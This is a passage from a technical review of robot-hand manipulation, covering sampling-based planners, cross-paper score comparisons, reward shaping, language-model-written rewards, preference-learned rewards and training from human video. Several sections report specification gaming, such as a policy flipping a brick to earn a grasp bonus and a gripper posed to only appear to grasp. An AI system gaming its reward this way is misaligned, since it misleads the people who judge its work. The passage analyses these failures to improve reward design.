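Another approach is to keep the rigid hand and the imperfect model but replace each plan almost as soon as the hand starts to follow it. Erez, Kolev and Todorov did this in *Receding-horizon online optimization for dexterous object manipulation*, with a four-finger robot that handled a cylinder. The user specified the desired effect on the object, and the system computed the finger motion in real time.

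*DROP* (Li, Culbertson and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the cube. It used the LEAP hand, a low-cost design with 16 motors, and tilted the palm down by 20 degrees so that the cube would slide off if the fingers did nothing. Three cameras tracked the cube. Each plan was a smooth curve of joint commands covering a short time ahead. The planner made 120 random variations of its current plan, and a physics simulator predicted what each would do to the cube. A cost function scored the predictions, and the planner built its next plan from the four best variations, a procedure called the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner repeated this 25 to 50 times a second, each time starting from the latest estimate of the cube's position, so it tested roughly 3,000 to 6,000 variations a second in simulation.

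Nobody specified the finger movements that the planner produced. In one rotation, the thumb and ring finger pinched the cube and lifted it, the index finger turned it about the axis between the two pinch points, and the fingers lowered it back onto the palm. Fingers sometimes moved to block the edge of the palm before a risky turn. In many of the plans, the cube slid along its edges and corners, a kind of motion that older planners had trouble finding.

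The camera estimates sometimes placed the cube partly inside a finger, which made the simulator produce large forces that do not exist in reality. The planner then chose movements that relied on these predicted forces, and the real hand got stuck. The team therefore ran a separate simulation in which a virtual spring pulled the cube towards the camera estimate while the simulated fingers stopped it from passing into them. Without this correction, the mean number of rotations fell by a third and the median by 60 per cent.

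DROP has a sim-to-real gap even though it involves no training. Li and colleagues compared CEM with predictive sampling, which keeps only the best variation. In simulation with accurate information, predictive sampling averaged 122 rotations and CEM averaged 95. On the real hand, predictive sampling averaged 1.9 and CEM averaged 21.3. As with OpenAI's two kinds of randomisation, the controller with the better simulated score did worse on hardware.

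The team then added errors to the simulation one at a time and ran five trials for each condition. When the planner overestimated by half how strongly the joints pull towards their commanded angles, predictive sampling fell to 1.2 rotations and CEM to 32. When the position estimates were noisy and a tenth of a second late, predictive sampling averaged 3.2 rotations and CEM 47. CEM builds on several good samples, so it presumably depends less on any single prediction being right. A method that follows gradients through the unsmoothed simulator never completed a rotation, in simulation or on hardware, which fits Pang and colleagues' results with exact gradients.

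### Scores on three hands

The learned systems closest to DROP are DeXtreme and OpenAI's 2018 block-turning hand, known as Dactyl. All three teams counted how many targets the hand reached in a row. A target counted once the cube was within 0.4 radian (about 23 degrees) of it, and a trial ended when the hand dropped the cube or went 80 seconds without reaching a target. The figures below come from Andrychowicz and colleagues, Handa and colleagues, and Li and colleagues.

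| System | Hand | Sensing | Targets | Trials | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dactyl, wrist locked (learned) | Shadow, 20 motors | Motion capture of fingertips and block | Flat face up, stop at 50 | 10 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 50 |
| Dactyl (learned) | Shadow, 20 motors | Motion capture of fingertips, 3 colour cameras for block | Flat face up, stop at 50 | 10 | 15.2 | 11.5 | 46 |
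| DeXtreme (learned) | Allegro, 16 motors | Joint angles, 3 colour cameras | Any orientation, no maximum | 10 on each of 3 days | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14.0, 20.5, 12.0 | 112 |
| DROP (planned) | LEAP, 16 motors | Joint angles, 3 colour-and-depth cameras | Any orientation, no maximum | 10 | 21.3 | 19.5 | 48 |
| DROP, same trials without the time limit | As above | As above | As above | 10 | 33.6 | 30.5 | 81 |

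Li and colleagues conclude that planning performed comparably to RL. The table supports this but does not show that either approach is better. Dactyl's best mean is 5.1 higher than DROP's, but the standard error of the difference is about 6.5, so chance could easily explain the gap. DeXtreme's means depend heavily on a few long runs, which OpenAI would have stopped at 50. If scores above 50 are counted as 50, DeXtreme's 30 trials average 21.4, almost exactly the same as DROP's mean.

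The ranking of the systems can depend on the 80-second limit. DROP's mean is below Dactyl's best result and DeXtreme's results on its two better days when the limit applies, but above all of them when it is removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and rightly call the limit arbitrary, but they could remove it only from their own trials. Some of the Dactyl and DeXtreme runs may also have ended at the limit and would otherwise have continued.

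Sensing also affects the comparison. Li and colleagues compare their system with the version of Dactyl that used motion capture, with markers on the block. Dactyl's result with cameras is lower than DROP's, though its cameras had no depth channel. But depth may not have helped DROP much. When the team trained the vision system without depth, the mean with no time limit rose from 33.6 to 43.7, and one run reached 128. The team attributed the rise to noise and relied instead on rotation speed, which was slightly better with depth. If noise can cause a difference that large, ten trials are too few to rank three different robots.

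The margins of error also can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues list DeXtreme's 27.8 ± 19.0 beside DROP's 21.3 ± 14.8, but the 19.0 is a 90 per cent confidence interval for the mean and the 14.8 is the standard deviation of ten scores. DeXtreme's standard deviation on that day was about 33, more than twice DROP's.

The targets differed in difficulty. Dactyl only had to bring the block to positions with a flat face up. DROP's targets could be any orientation, and each was at least 90 degrees from the one before, according to the project page from Caltech AMBER, the laboratory behind DROP. In all three systems, the cube could pass through the target without stopping. Handa and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which the cube had to stay within the tolerance for ten frames in a row. The daily means fell from between 21 and 28 to between 17 and 21, and the longest run fell from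 112 to 45. A complete specification of the task therefore has to include whether the cube must stay at the target orientation.

The condition of the hardware also varied. DeXtreme ran most of its trials on a hand with a loose wire in the thumb. The hand's ribbon cables sometimes broke or burned, and it had to sit idle for several hours after 10 to 15 trials. Because of breakages, OpenAI collected its results at different times, and the repairs in between changed the robot. Li and colleagues noticed no significant wear.

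DeXtreme's best policies trained for 60 hours on eight graphics processors. DROP's controller needed no training, but it occupied a server-grade processor the whole time the hand was moving. Halving the number of futures it simulated cut the mean by about 20 per cent.

Newer learned systems are not much easier to compare with DROP. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) comes closest to DROP's set-up. It uses a LEAP hand at the same 20-degree tilt and counts consecutive rotations over ten trials, but with one camera instead of three. The paper claims only "early signs" of robust reorientation. The cube sometimes wedged between the fingers and the palm, and the index finger and thumb occasionally locked together because the hand flexed. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) instead counts a trial as successful if the hand holds the object for at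 least 10 seconds and turns it by at least 0.15 of a turn, or 54 degrees. A hand could succeed in every trial without reaching one of DROP's targets. For this reason, Pei warns against ranking systems by scores from different papers.

### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found conditions in which sampling fails. *House of Dextra* (2025) tried CEM and a related method on a cube with the LEAP hand, which a learned policy had already used to rotate objects. The planners used 40 samples instead of DROP's 120 and started from five different grasps. They never kept the cube in the hand for more than three seconds or completed a rotation. Many plans were jittery, or threw the cube because a throw earned some reward for rotation before the cube fell. The smaller number of samples may partly explain the failure, but DROP still averaged 27 rotations with 60 samples and no time limit. The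 difference in reward probably mattered too, since Li and colleagues had tuned DROP's cost function to favour a secure hold over speed.

Smoothing, however, has continued to do well in simulation. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), a sampling planner with 1,024 samples failed to reorient a cube in the hand, while a planner that used gradients succeeded. When the cube lay on a table, only the version whose gradients accounted for contact from a distance both turned the cube and kept it in place.

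Other work tries to make the search itself more efficient. With 16 joints and four control points for each, even a quarter of a second of motion takes 64 numbers to describe, so random variations cover the space very thinly. *Global Sampling-Based Trajectory Optimization for Contact-Rich Manipulation via KernelSOS* (2026) tested a more global search on this problem with a LEAP hand and found that predictive sampling levelled off at much worse solutions than the global search. *Do My Samples Help?* (2026) examines how to divide limited computation when such a planner runs on a real robot.

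### How far a planner is easier to check

The KernelSOS study also shows how short a planner's goal can be. If θ_t is the angle between the cube's orientation and the target at time t, its cost is in essence

J = Σ θ_t² Δt + θ_T²,

where Δt is the length of a time step and T is the end of the plan. An engineer can see at once that the formula covers orientation and nothing else. It has no limit on finger force and no explicit penalty for letting the cube drift towards the edge of the palm. Adding a term for either takes a line of code, and the planner uses it the next time it plans.

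The reward used to train a policy is just as readable. DeXtreme's includes penalties for fast joint movement, abrupt commands and a cube that strays from its place in the hand. But the reward shapes the policy only during training, so changing a penalty means retraining and then checking whether the new policy behaves as intended. Handa and colleagues could make one useful change after training, which was to filter the policy's commands more heavily so that the hand moved more gently.

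Even a readable cost function can produce behaviour its designer did not want, such as the thrown cubes in *House of Dextra*. Its terms also trade off against each other, so a large gain in rotation can outweigh a penalty for excessive force. A planner can instead treat the force limit as a hard constraint and reject any plan that breaks it. This check still relies on the simulator's predicted forces, which depend on its friction coefficient and on the cube's position as estimated from the cameras.

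Sampling can also fail to find a good plan even if one exists. In simulation, even with accurate information, CEM got stuck and ran out of time in four of its five trials. Its plans depend on random draws, so the same cube in the same position can lead to different finger movements, and a single test won't show all of them.

Gradient-based planning can offer a stronger guarantee, but it can take a long time to compute. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) computes a plan for an Allegro hand together with a tube, a set of states for each moment that should contain the actual motion despite the errors introduced by smoothing the contact dynamics. The computation took 610 seconds for a single 90-degree turn of a cube. When the researchers ran the plan with the original contact dynamics, the motion stayed inside the tube and the cube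 finished within 9 mm and 2.2 degrees of its goal. This improves on checking plans by trial alone, because the certificate covers every disturbance that the model allows for. Like the two-finger certificate, it holds only as far as the friction and mechanics in the model match those of the real hand.

Planners have a clearer advantage in diagnosing failures. In Li and colleagues' simulations, errors in the joint model mostly left the cube stuck, while errors in the position estimate mostly led to drops. An engineer who sees many drops can therefore check the cameras first. Handa and colleagues had fewer clues to explain why policies trained with identical settings but different random seeds behaved quite differently on the real hand. They suspected that many policies score about equally in simulation but not in reality, and the policies' weights did not show in advance which would work.

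However, a learned policy can be less sensitive to errors in the model. By the end of training, DeXtreme's policy had practised with cube friction ranging from 1 to 160 per cent of the simulator's standard value. DROP planned with one model at a time, and Li and colleagues observed that it often chose risky actions, possibly because real physics differed from the simulator's. They left planning across several versions of the physics for future work because it multiplies the number of simulations the computer must finish before the hand can move.

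Some systems learn a physics model and plan with it. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a system that uses 20 minutes to two hours of data per task to learn how a hand and object move, then searches for actions during the task. Because the goal is kept outside the network, the researchers could sometimes reuse a model for a related task without further training. An engineer can read and change the goal here as easily as in DROP, but the learned physics model is as hard to inspect as a learned policy.

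## Rewards for stacking bricks and spinning pens

Rotating a cube suits reinforcement learning because one angle measures how far the cube still has to turn. For most other manual skills, the designer has to invent a measure of progress, and training then favours any motion that raises it, including motions the designer did not intend.

### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, which is much simpler than the hands described so far. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps, and the reward at each step depended on how far the policy had got in the task.

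| Stage reached | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

The second row relies on the paper's assumption that a brick at that height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But one version of the reward used the height of the wrong point on the brick, and the policy learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies this point as the brick's underside. Flipping the brick raised its underside to the top, which earned the same bonus as a real grasp.

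*Specification gaming* gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the brick's underside. One of its authors corrected this in a reply under Krakovna's copy of the article on the forum LessWrong. The policy received a fixed bonus whenever the underside was more than 3 cm up, so lifting the brick higher after the flip earned no extra reward.

Krakovna and colleagues list two conditions that the reward left out. The brick's top face has to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face has to line up with the top of the other brick. Both seem obvious once someone has seen the flip, but a person asking a friend to stack two bricks wouldn't mention either.

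At the rates in the table, stacking would still have earned more than flipping. A flip after one second would earn 0.25 for each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5, while a stack completed after five seconds would earn 50 over the last 50 steps. But random motion will tip a brick over far sooner than it will stack one, so training presumably converged on flipping before the policy had ever received the larger reward.

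The team ran into two other failures while designing the reward. Some policies gripped the brick in ways unsuitable for stacking. Others held the brick up and never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before gaining the stacking reward. Suppose 60 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 60 × 0.25 = 15. Trying to stack it takes ten steps without reward, then earns 50 if it works and nothing if the brick falls. Trying therefore earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time, and a policy still learning to stack will rarely succeed that often.

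### Shaping and its weights

Reward shaping means rewarding the intermediate stages of a task. Popov and colleagues compared four rewards, training ten policies with each. When they rewarded only the finished stack, none of the policies learned the task. With a bonus for grasping, the policies learned to grasp, but slowly. A further bonus for reaching the brick sped this up, but they still learned nothing beyond the grasp. They learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second.

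A hand with many fingers can touch an object in many more ways, so its designer has more to specify. Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, divide each task into contact goals and object goals. To pass an object between a robot's two hands, for example, the first hand has to touch the object and lift it to a point near the second hand. The second hand then has to touch it and carry it to its final position. The team puts markers on the simulated object where a finger could usefully touch it. For one hand, the contact reward is

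r = Σ 1/(1 + α d_i),

where d_i is the distance from fingertip i to the nearest marker and α sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. If α is 50 per metre, a fingertip on a marker earns 1 and a fingertip 2 cm away earns 0.5. The formula contains no forces, so a finger that barely touches the marker earns as much as one that grips firmly.

Designers often combine progress and contact terms with penalties for drops, motor effort and jerky commands. They multiply each term by a weight and add up the results. The table below uses invented numbers for a hand that can either turn a cube by 90 degrees or hold it still.

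| Term and weight | Turning the cube | Holding it still |
|---|---|---|
| Progress: +1 per 10 degrees | 90 degrees: +9 | None: 0 |
| Drops: −20 each | 10 per cent chance: −2 | No chance: 0 |
| Smoothness: −0.05 per unit of change in the commands | 20 units: −1 | None: 0 |
| Contact: +1 per fingertip touching, on average | 3 fingertips: +3 | 4 fingertips: +4 |
| Effort: −0.05 per unit | 60 units: −3 | 20 units: −1 |
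| **Total** | **+6** | **+3** |
| **Total if effort costs 0.15 per unit** | **0** | **+1** |

With the original weights, turning scores 3 points more than holding still. If an engineer triples the effort penalty to protect the motors, the penalty becomes 9 points for turning and 3 for holding still, so holding still scores more. The two tie when the penalty is 0.125 points per unit of effort. The engineer would have trouble guessing that figure in advance because it depends on every other row of the table.

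The comparison also depends on the policy's skill. Even with the original weights, turning the cube earns more than holding it only if the hand drops it in fewer than a quarter of attempts. An untrained policy will drop it more often, so it may learn to hold the cube still before it learns to turn it.

Potential-based shaping removes one of these problems. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns

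γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Apart from the discount, lifting the brick would earn 0.25 once and lowering it would cost the same amount, so the arm would gain nothing by holding the brick in the air. Krakovna and colleagues warn that other forms of shaping can change which policy is best. In their example, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

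Potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the rest of the reward, so if the test for a finished stack is wrong, the best policy will still be wrong. An effort penalty cannot be written as potential-based shaping, because the designer adds it to change which policy is best. The designer still has to set its weight by trial and error.

### Reward code from a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of RL researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said the results were suboptimal. Eureka uses a language model, GPT-4 in most experiments, to design the rewards. The model received the simulator's source code and a task description, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions as code. The system trained a policy with each one and measured the result with a separate task score,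 such as whether the object reached its goal. It then sent the best candidate back to the model for revision, along with a record of how the value of each reward term had changed during training.

The team ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, producing up to 400 candidate rewards. When it sent back only the task score, without the record of individual reward terms, results on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average.

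The code is readable. One published example, for turning an object, gives a weight of 0.5 to matching the target orientation, 0.3 to keeping a fingertip near the object and −0.2 to a term named as a penalty on rotation speed. When the speed v is above 0.5, this last term equals exp(−5(v − 0.5)), which is largest just above the threshold and almost zero by v = 1.5. A fairly slow turn is therefore penalized more than a fast spin, which is probably the reverse of what an engineer would expect from the name. Eureka selects rewards by the task score that the trained policy achieves, so an odd term can remain as long as the policy succeeds.

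The team tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. In the paper's abstract, they report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 24 of the tasks (83 per cent), with an average improvement of 52 per cent. In the main text, they describe Eureka as exceeding or matching the experts on what appear to be the same 24 tasks, so the 83 per cent may include ties. The training settings had been chosen to suit the expert rewards, which if anything favoured the experts. But Eureka could try hundreds of candidate rewards against the same score later used to compare it with the experts.

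Eureka's best-known result is a simulated Shadow hand that spins a pen around its fingers. Eureka first generated a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy with it. It then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, while policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single cycle. The reward was therefore not enough on its own, and a person still had to choose the order of training. Eureka did not test the spin on a physical hand.

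A higher task score also leaves much about the motion unknown. Twenty of the 29 tasks used a pair of simulated Shadow hands, and their scores recorded only success or failure. A policy could have squeezed an object hard enough to crack it and still counted as successful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task score may not fully match what people want. In a separate experiment with a running humanoid, they replaced the score with a person's written comments on the motion. Of 20 people shown videos, a large majority preferred the resulting gait, which was slower but steadier, to the one from the original search.

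### Learning the reward from people

People can often recognise good motion that they could not describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this ability. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R_1 and R_2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

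P = e^(R_1) / (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2)).

For instance, a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. The policy trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing new clips.

Rewards learned from human comparisons can capture how a robot moves as well as what it achieves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. The robot trained with that reward did a backflip too, but OpenAI thought it looked much less elegant.

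The same article reports a failure in a grasping task. The reward was the network's prediction of what a person would prefer after watching the clips. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The reward did not require contact between the fingers and the object, which the evaluators could not judge from a flat image. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

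Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stops a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. This works when people can see the error, but in the grasping task the people were mistaken, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. Such mistakes are more likely with a dexterous hand because its fingers often hide the contacts, and no camera angle directly shows how hard the fingers press.

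### Reward models that watch video

Many recent systems replace the human judge with a reward model. This network, built on a pretrained image-and-text model, scores the robot's observed behaviour against a written instruction, so one reward model can serve many tasks without a new formula for each. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots.

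Their tests focus on cases where appearances and results differ. In some videos, the robot makes the right movement without the intended effect, or puts the object in the wrong place. In others, it achieves the goal and then undoes it. The team also shows evaluators the same attempt with and without the camera view that would show whether it succeeded.

The best evaluators ranked complete attempts well enough to pick out good ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable, because they tracked how far the attempt had progressed more closely than the state of the task. The usual check on these models can miss this fault, because it tests whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher than earlier ones, and a score that simply rose with time would pass. None of the 27 evaluators signalled that the decisive view was missing, so the weakness behind the 2017 grasping failure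 remains.

*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of scoring mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed partly to estimate a robot's progress. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. It gave 5 out of 5 to another that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air when the video ended. During training, errors like these weaken behaviour that works and strengthen behaviour that doesn't. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can also lead to contradictory scores for the same motion.

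How much these errors matter depends on how an engineer uses the score. Choosing the best of ten recorded attempts requires only a roughly correct ranking. RL needs a more accurate score, because it changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, which leads the policy towards the model's errors. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a fixed reward model could increase both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement. Krakovna and colleagues predicted in 2020 that better learning algorithms would find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

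### A completed weighing and a valid one

Deciding what counts as success is also a problem for policies that learn without a reward. *Labimus* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a humanoid robot that weighs powder on a laboratory balance. Its policies learn from demonstrations, and the team judges them by whether the robot completed a task and whether the result was within the tolerance that a real procedure requires. For the powder, the target is 0.850 g and the tolerance is 0.001 g.

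So far the team has measured the difference between completed and valid attempts only for an easier step, placing a small dish called a weighing boat on the balance. In 150 attempts, the robot got the boat onto the pan eight times (5.3 per cent). Five of those placements (3.3 per cent of all attempts) were valid, meaning the boat was within 15 mm of the centre. With only eight completions, the true proportion of valid ones could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent. The team has not yet evaluated the weighing itself, so three misplaced boats are too little evidence for its conclusion that successful policies "often fail" to meet the tolerances.

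The benchmark's design is stronger evidence than its results. Besides the two pass rates, it gives partial credit for a seven-step procedure, in which scooping and weighing the powder is worth 35 per cent. A robot that opened and closed the doors, placed the boat, zeroed the balance and picked up the spatula could therefore score 65 per cent without weighing anything. The team intends this score to help locate failures, but if it were used as a reward, it would give a robot most of the credit for preparation alone.

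The benchmark also leaves out some of what a chemist does. A language model converts the written procedure into steps that the simulator can check and discards instructions with no physical effect, such as waiting for the reading to stabilise. A chemist who skipped that step could write down the wrong mass.

### Rewarding only success

One response to these problems is to drop shaping and use a sparse reward, which is given only when the task is finished. A policy then cannot earn reward for half-finished work, and the designer only has to define success and has no weights to balance.

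A policy rewarded only for a completed stack may never begin to learn. Suppose random motion leads to a grasp in one attempt out of 1,000, and one grasp in 10,000 leads by chance to a stack. The policy would then need about 10 million attempts to get its first reward, or more than two years of simulated time at 7.5 seconds per attempt. Lin and colleagues note that fingers make this worse because they add so many possible patterns of contact.

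Popov and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful motion, so some attempts began with the stack almost complete. From these starting points, the sparse reward was sufficient, and every policy learned the task within 1 million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. With the full shaped reward and ordinary starting points, training took up to 10 million steps. However, the successful motions came from a controller that the team had already trained, so the task had to be solved by other means first. Lin and colleagues reduced this preparation for hands. An operator moved the simulated hands around the object for less than 30 seconds per task, without having to complete it, and training started from the resulting poses.

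A sparse reward can contain the same mistake as a shaped one. When Popov and colleagues trained grasping as a separate task, they again counted an attempt as successful if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. If the program had measured the height from the brick's underside, a flipped brick would have counted as a successful grasp. A reward model that judges success can make similar errors, as in the example of the monkey held above the towel.

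Even a correct test of success measures almost nothing about how the hand does the task, apart from speed. The stacking policy earned 1 point for every step in which the bricks were stacked, at 20 steps per second. Finishing a second sooner therefore earned 20 more points, but setting the brick down gently earned nothing. The designer could count a stack as successful only if no finger had pressed with more than 5 N, but then even fewer early attempts would earn a reward, and the simulator would have to predict contact forces accurately. Demonstrations can convey some of the desired manner without a formula, and a force limit outside the policy can apply regardless of the reward.

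## Teaching a robot hand from human video

A designer who cannot write a good reward can use behaviour cloning instead, which replaces the reward with recorded actions to imitate. Such recordings have been scarce for robot hands. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) points out that dexterous manipulation has no internet-scale dataset comparable to those for text and images. But people use their hands all day, and a head-mounted camera can film them doing so.

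Zheng, Niu and colleagues, based mainly at NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of such first-person video to train a policy for the Sharpa Wave, a hand with 22 active DoF (*EgoScale*, 2026). They then added about 50 hours of specially recorded human data and 4 hours of robot data.

### From filmed fingers to joint targets

A video contains no motor commands, so the team had to compute them. Software first estimates how the camera moved and locates 21 points on each hand, including the wrist. Removing the camera's motion gives the wrist's path through the room. If W_t is the wrist's position and orientation at time t, the policy learns the change since the start of a short sequence,

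ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ W_t.

The same reach therefore produces the same numbers in a kitchen and in a workshop, wherever the person was looking.

The next step, retargeting, converts the finger points into joint angles for the robot. For every frame, an optimiser searches for the 22 angles that best match a model of the robot hand to the human hand without exceeding any joint's limits. It starts from the previous frame's solution, and a filter smooths the resulting jitter. A designer still has to choose weights for the optimiser's several objectives, though these weights concern the shape of the hand and not the task.

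The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a pretrained image-and-text model and outputs robot actions. It takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a short sequence of wrist movements and finger angles. Training had three stages.

| Stage | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20,854 hours of human video covering 6,015 tasks | Variety |
| Aligned training | About 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings, on 344 tabletop tasks | Matching human motion to the robot's cameras and joints |
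| Fine-tuning | 20 or 100 robot demonstrations per test task | The task itself |

Hand tracking is noisy in most of the video, but the team also used 829 hours from EgoDex, in which an Apple headset tracked the fingers more precisely. In the aligned stage, people wore the same gloves and wrist trackers that operators used to steer the robot, and the cameras had the same viewpoints as the robot's cameras.

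### What twenty times more video changed

Zheng and colleagues tested the policy on a real robot with five tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck and sorting it by colour, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid with a syringe. To isolate the effect of the video, they left out the aligned stage and fine-tuned models pretrained on different amounts of video. The average task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

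The team trained each model with two random seeds and usually ran ten trials per task for each, so each average covers a little over 100 trials. For the bottles, the paper gives 16 trials in one place and 12 in another. An image overlay helped the evaluators start each trial with the objects in nearly the same positions. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores apply to a narrower range of conditions.

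The scores give partial credit. In the tongs task, grasping the tongs earns 0.4 and putting them back on the table earns 0.2, so a robot could score 0.6 without touching the fruit. A card inserted incorrectly can still earn 0.7. An average of 0.71 is therefore possible even if few attempts succeed completely. The team recorded complete successes separately and reports that the full recipe improved the average success rate by 54 per cent over a model without pretraining.

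Zheng and colleagues also measured how accurately each model predicted wrist and finger motion in 2,000 videos that they had kept out of training. The mean squared error L closely followed the line

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D.

D is presumably in thousands of hours. The paper defines it as the number of hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. If D is in thousands, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, and each doubling of the data lowered it by about 0.002. The line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it must flatten before then.

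The prediction error closely tracked the robot's score, although the comparison covered only five dataset sizes. If the relationship holds, engineers can estimate whether more video is helping before they run a robot. But the error measures how well a model predicts what people did, and a policy can match a person's motion closely on average and still fail at the moment when a card has to separate from the deck.

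Between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, the score rose by an average of 0.095 per doubling. At that rate it would reach 1.0 at roughly 170,000 hours, but a score with a maximum will probably level off earlier, and the team declines to extrapolate. Pei cites press reports of collections from wearable devices ranging from 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours, so some companies may already have enough data to test whether the trend continues.

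The aligned stage mattered most when robot data was scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones, the full recipe scored 0.88 at folding a shirt. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing bottle caps, with the same number of demonstrations for each of three bottles. Models that had skipped either of the first two stages failed. The paper reports these figures as success rates, but 20 pass-or-fail trials cannot produce a rate of 0.88, so that figure may be an average of partial scores.

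### What takes the place of a reward

The scoring sheet for the shirt was not used in training. The recordings define correct behaviour in the situations they cover, and the instruction is supposed to select which recorded skill to use. In other situations, the behaviour depends on how the network generalises from the recordings, and nobody has written that down.

A recording does not show which of its features matter. If someone puts a red ball in a bowl, the policy could learn to pick up the red ball, the nearer ball or the ball on the left. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HandsOn*, a benchmark with simulated 20-joint hands, using recorded scenes of two balls. They gave four vision-language-action models an instruction that named the other ball, not the one picked up in the recording, and checked where each policy would move the hand. DM0.5 headed for the ball from the recording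 in only 10 per cent of scenes, but HY-Embodied did so in 57 per cent and LingBot-VLA in 71 per cent, almost the same as with the correct instruction. For those two policies, the object's name did little to specify the task, although every training example had included it.

Designers also decide which features of a person's hand motion the policy must copy. When Zheng and colleagues trained only on wrist motion, the policies often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Training on fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors could produce implausible joint angles and break contact. Training on joint angles gave the most consistent results. It also helped with a different robot, which had a three-fingered, 7-DoF hand, after the team added some data from that robot.

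Ordinary video does not record grip force. Suppose a joint controller makes a fingertip press with 1 N for every millimetre between its actual position and its target. For the fingertip to press a wet glass with 6 N, its target has to be 6 mm beneath the surface of the glass. A person's fingertip stays on the surface however hard it presses, so a policy that copied the tracked position exactly would touch the glass with almost no force. Demonstrations in which a person operates the robot remotely can partly correct this, because the operator's fingers close on air and the recorded targets can lie inside the object. But the operator has to judge the force mostly by eye.

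Researchers are trying to add the touch information that video lacks. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses demonstrations that combine first-person video with touch measurements, while *Ego2Contact* (2026) aims to predict touch from the video. Predictions from video could at best recover forces that leave a visible sign, such as a dent in a sponge. A dry glass and a slightly damp one may look identical but need quite different grips.

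### Conflicting demonstrations

Two good demonstrations can also conflict. If half the examples turn an object 90 degrees clockwise and half turn it 90 degrees anticlockwise, a policy trained to minimise squared error will output the average, zero, and not turn the object at all. Many newer policies instead use methods called diffusion and flow matching to learn the whole range of recorded actions and draw one at random. EgoScale's policy uses flow matching. Drawing one action avoids the average, but the policy may draw a clockwise turn one time and an anticlockwise turn the next.

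Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, studied this with computer-generated demonstrations of two simulated robot arms turning a cylinder 60 cm across by 180 degrees. One set came from the tree-search planner of Pang and colleagues, which picks random intermediate goals and sometimes moves the object away from its final position. The other came from a greedy planner that always moves towards the goal and changes its grip only when a joint reaches its limit. The team trained the same kind of diffusion policy on each set and ran each policy from 100 starting positions.

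| Demonstrations | Random tree search | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

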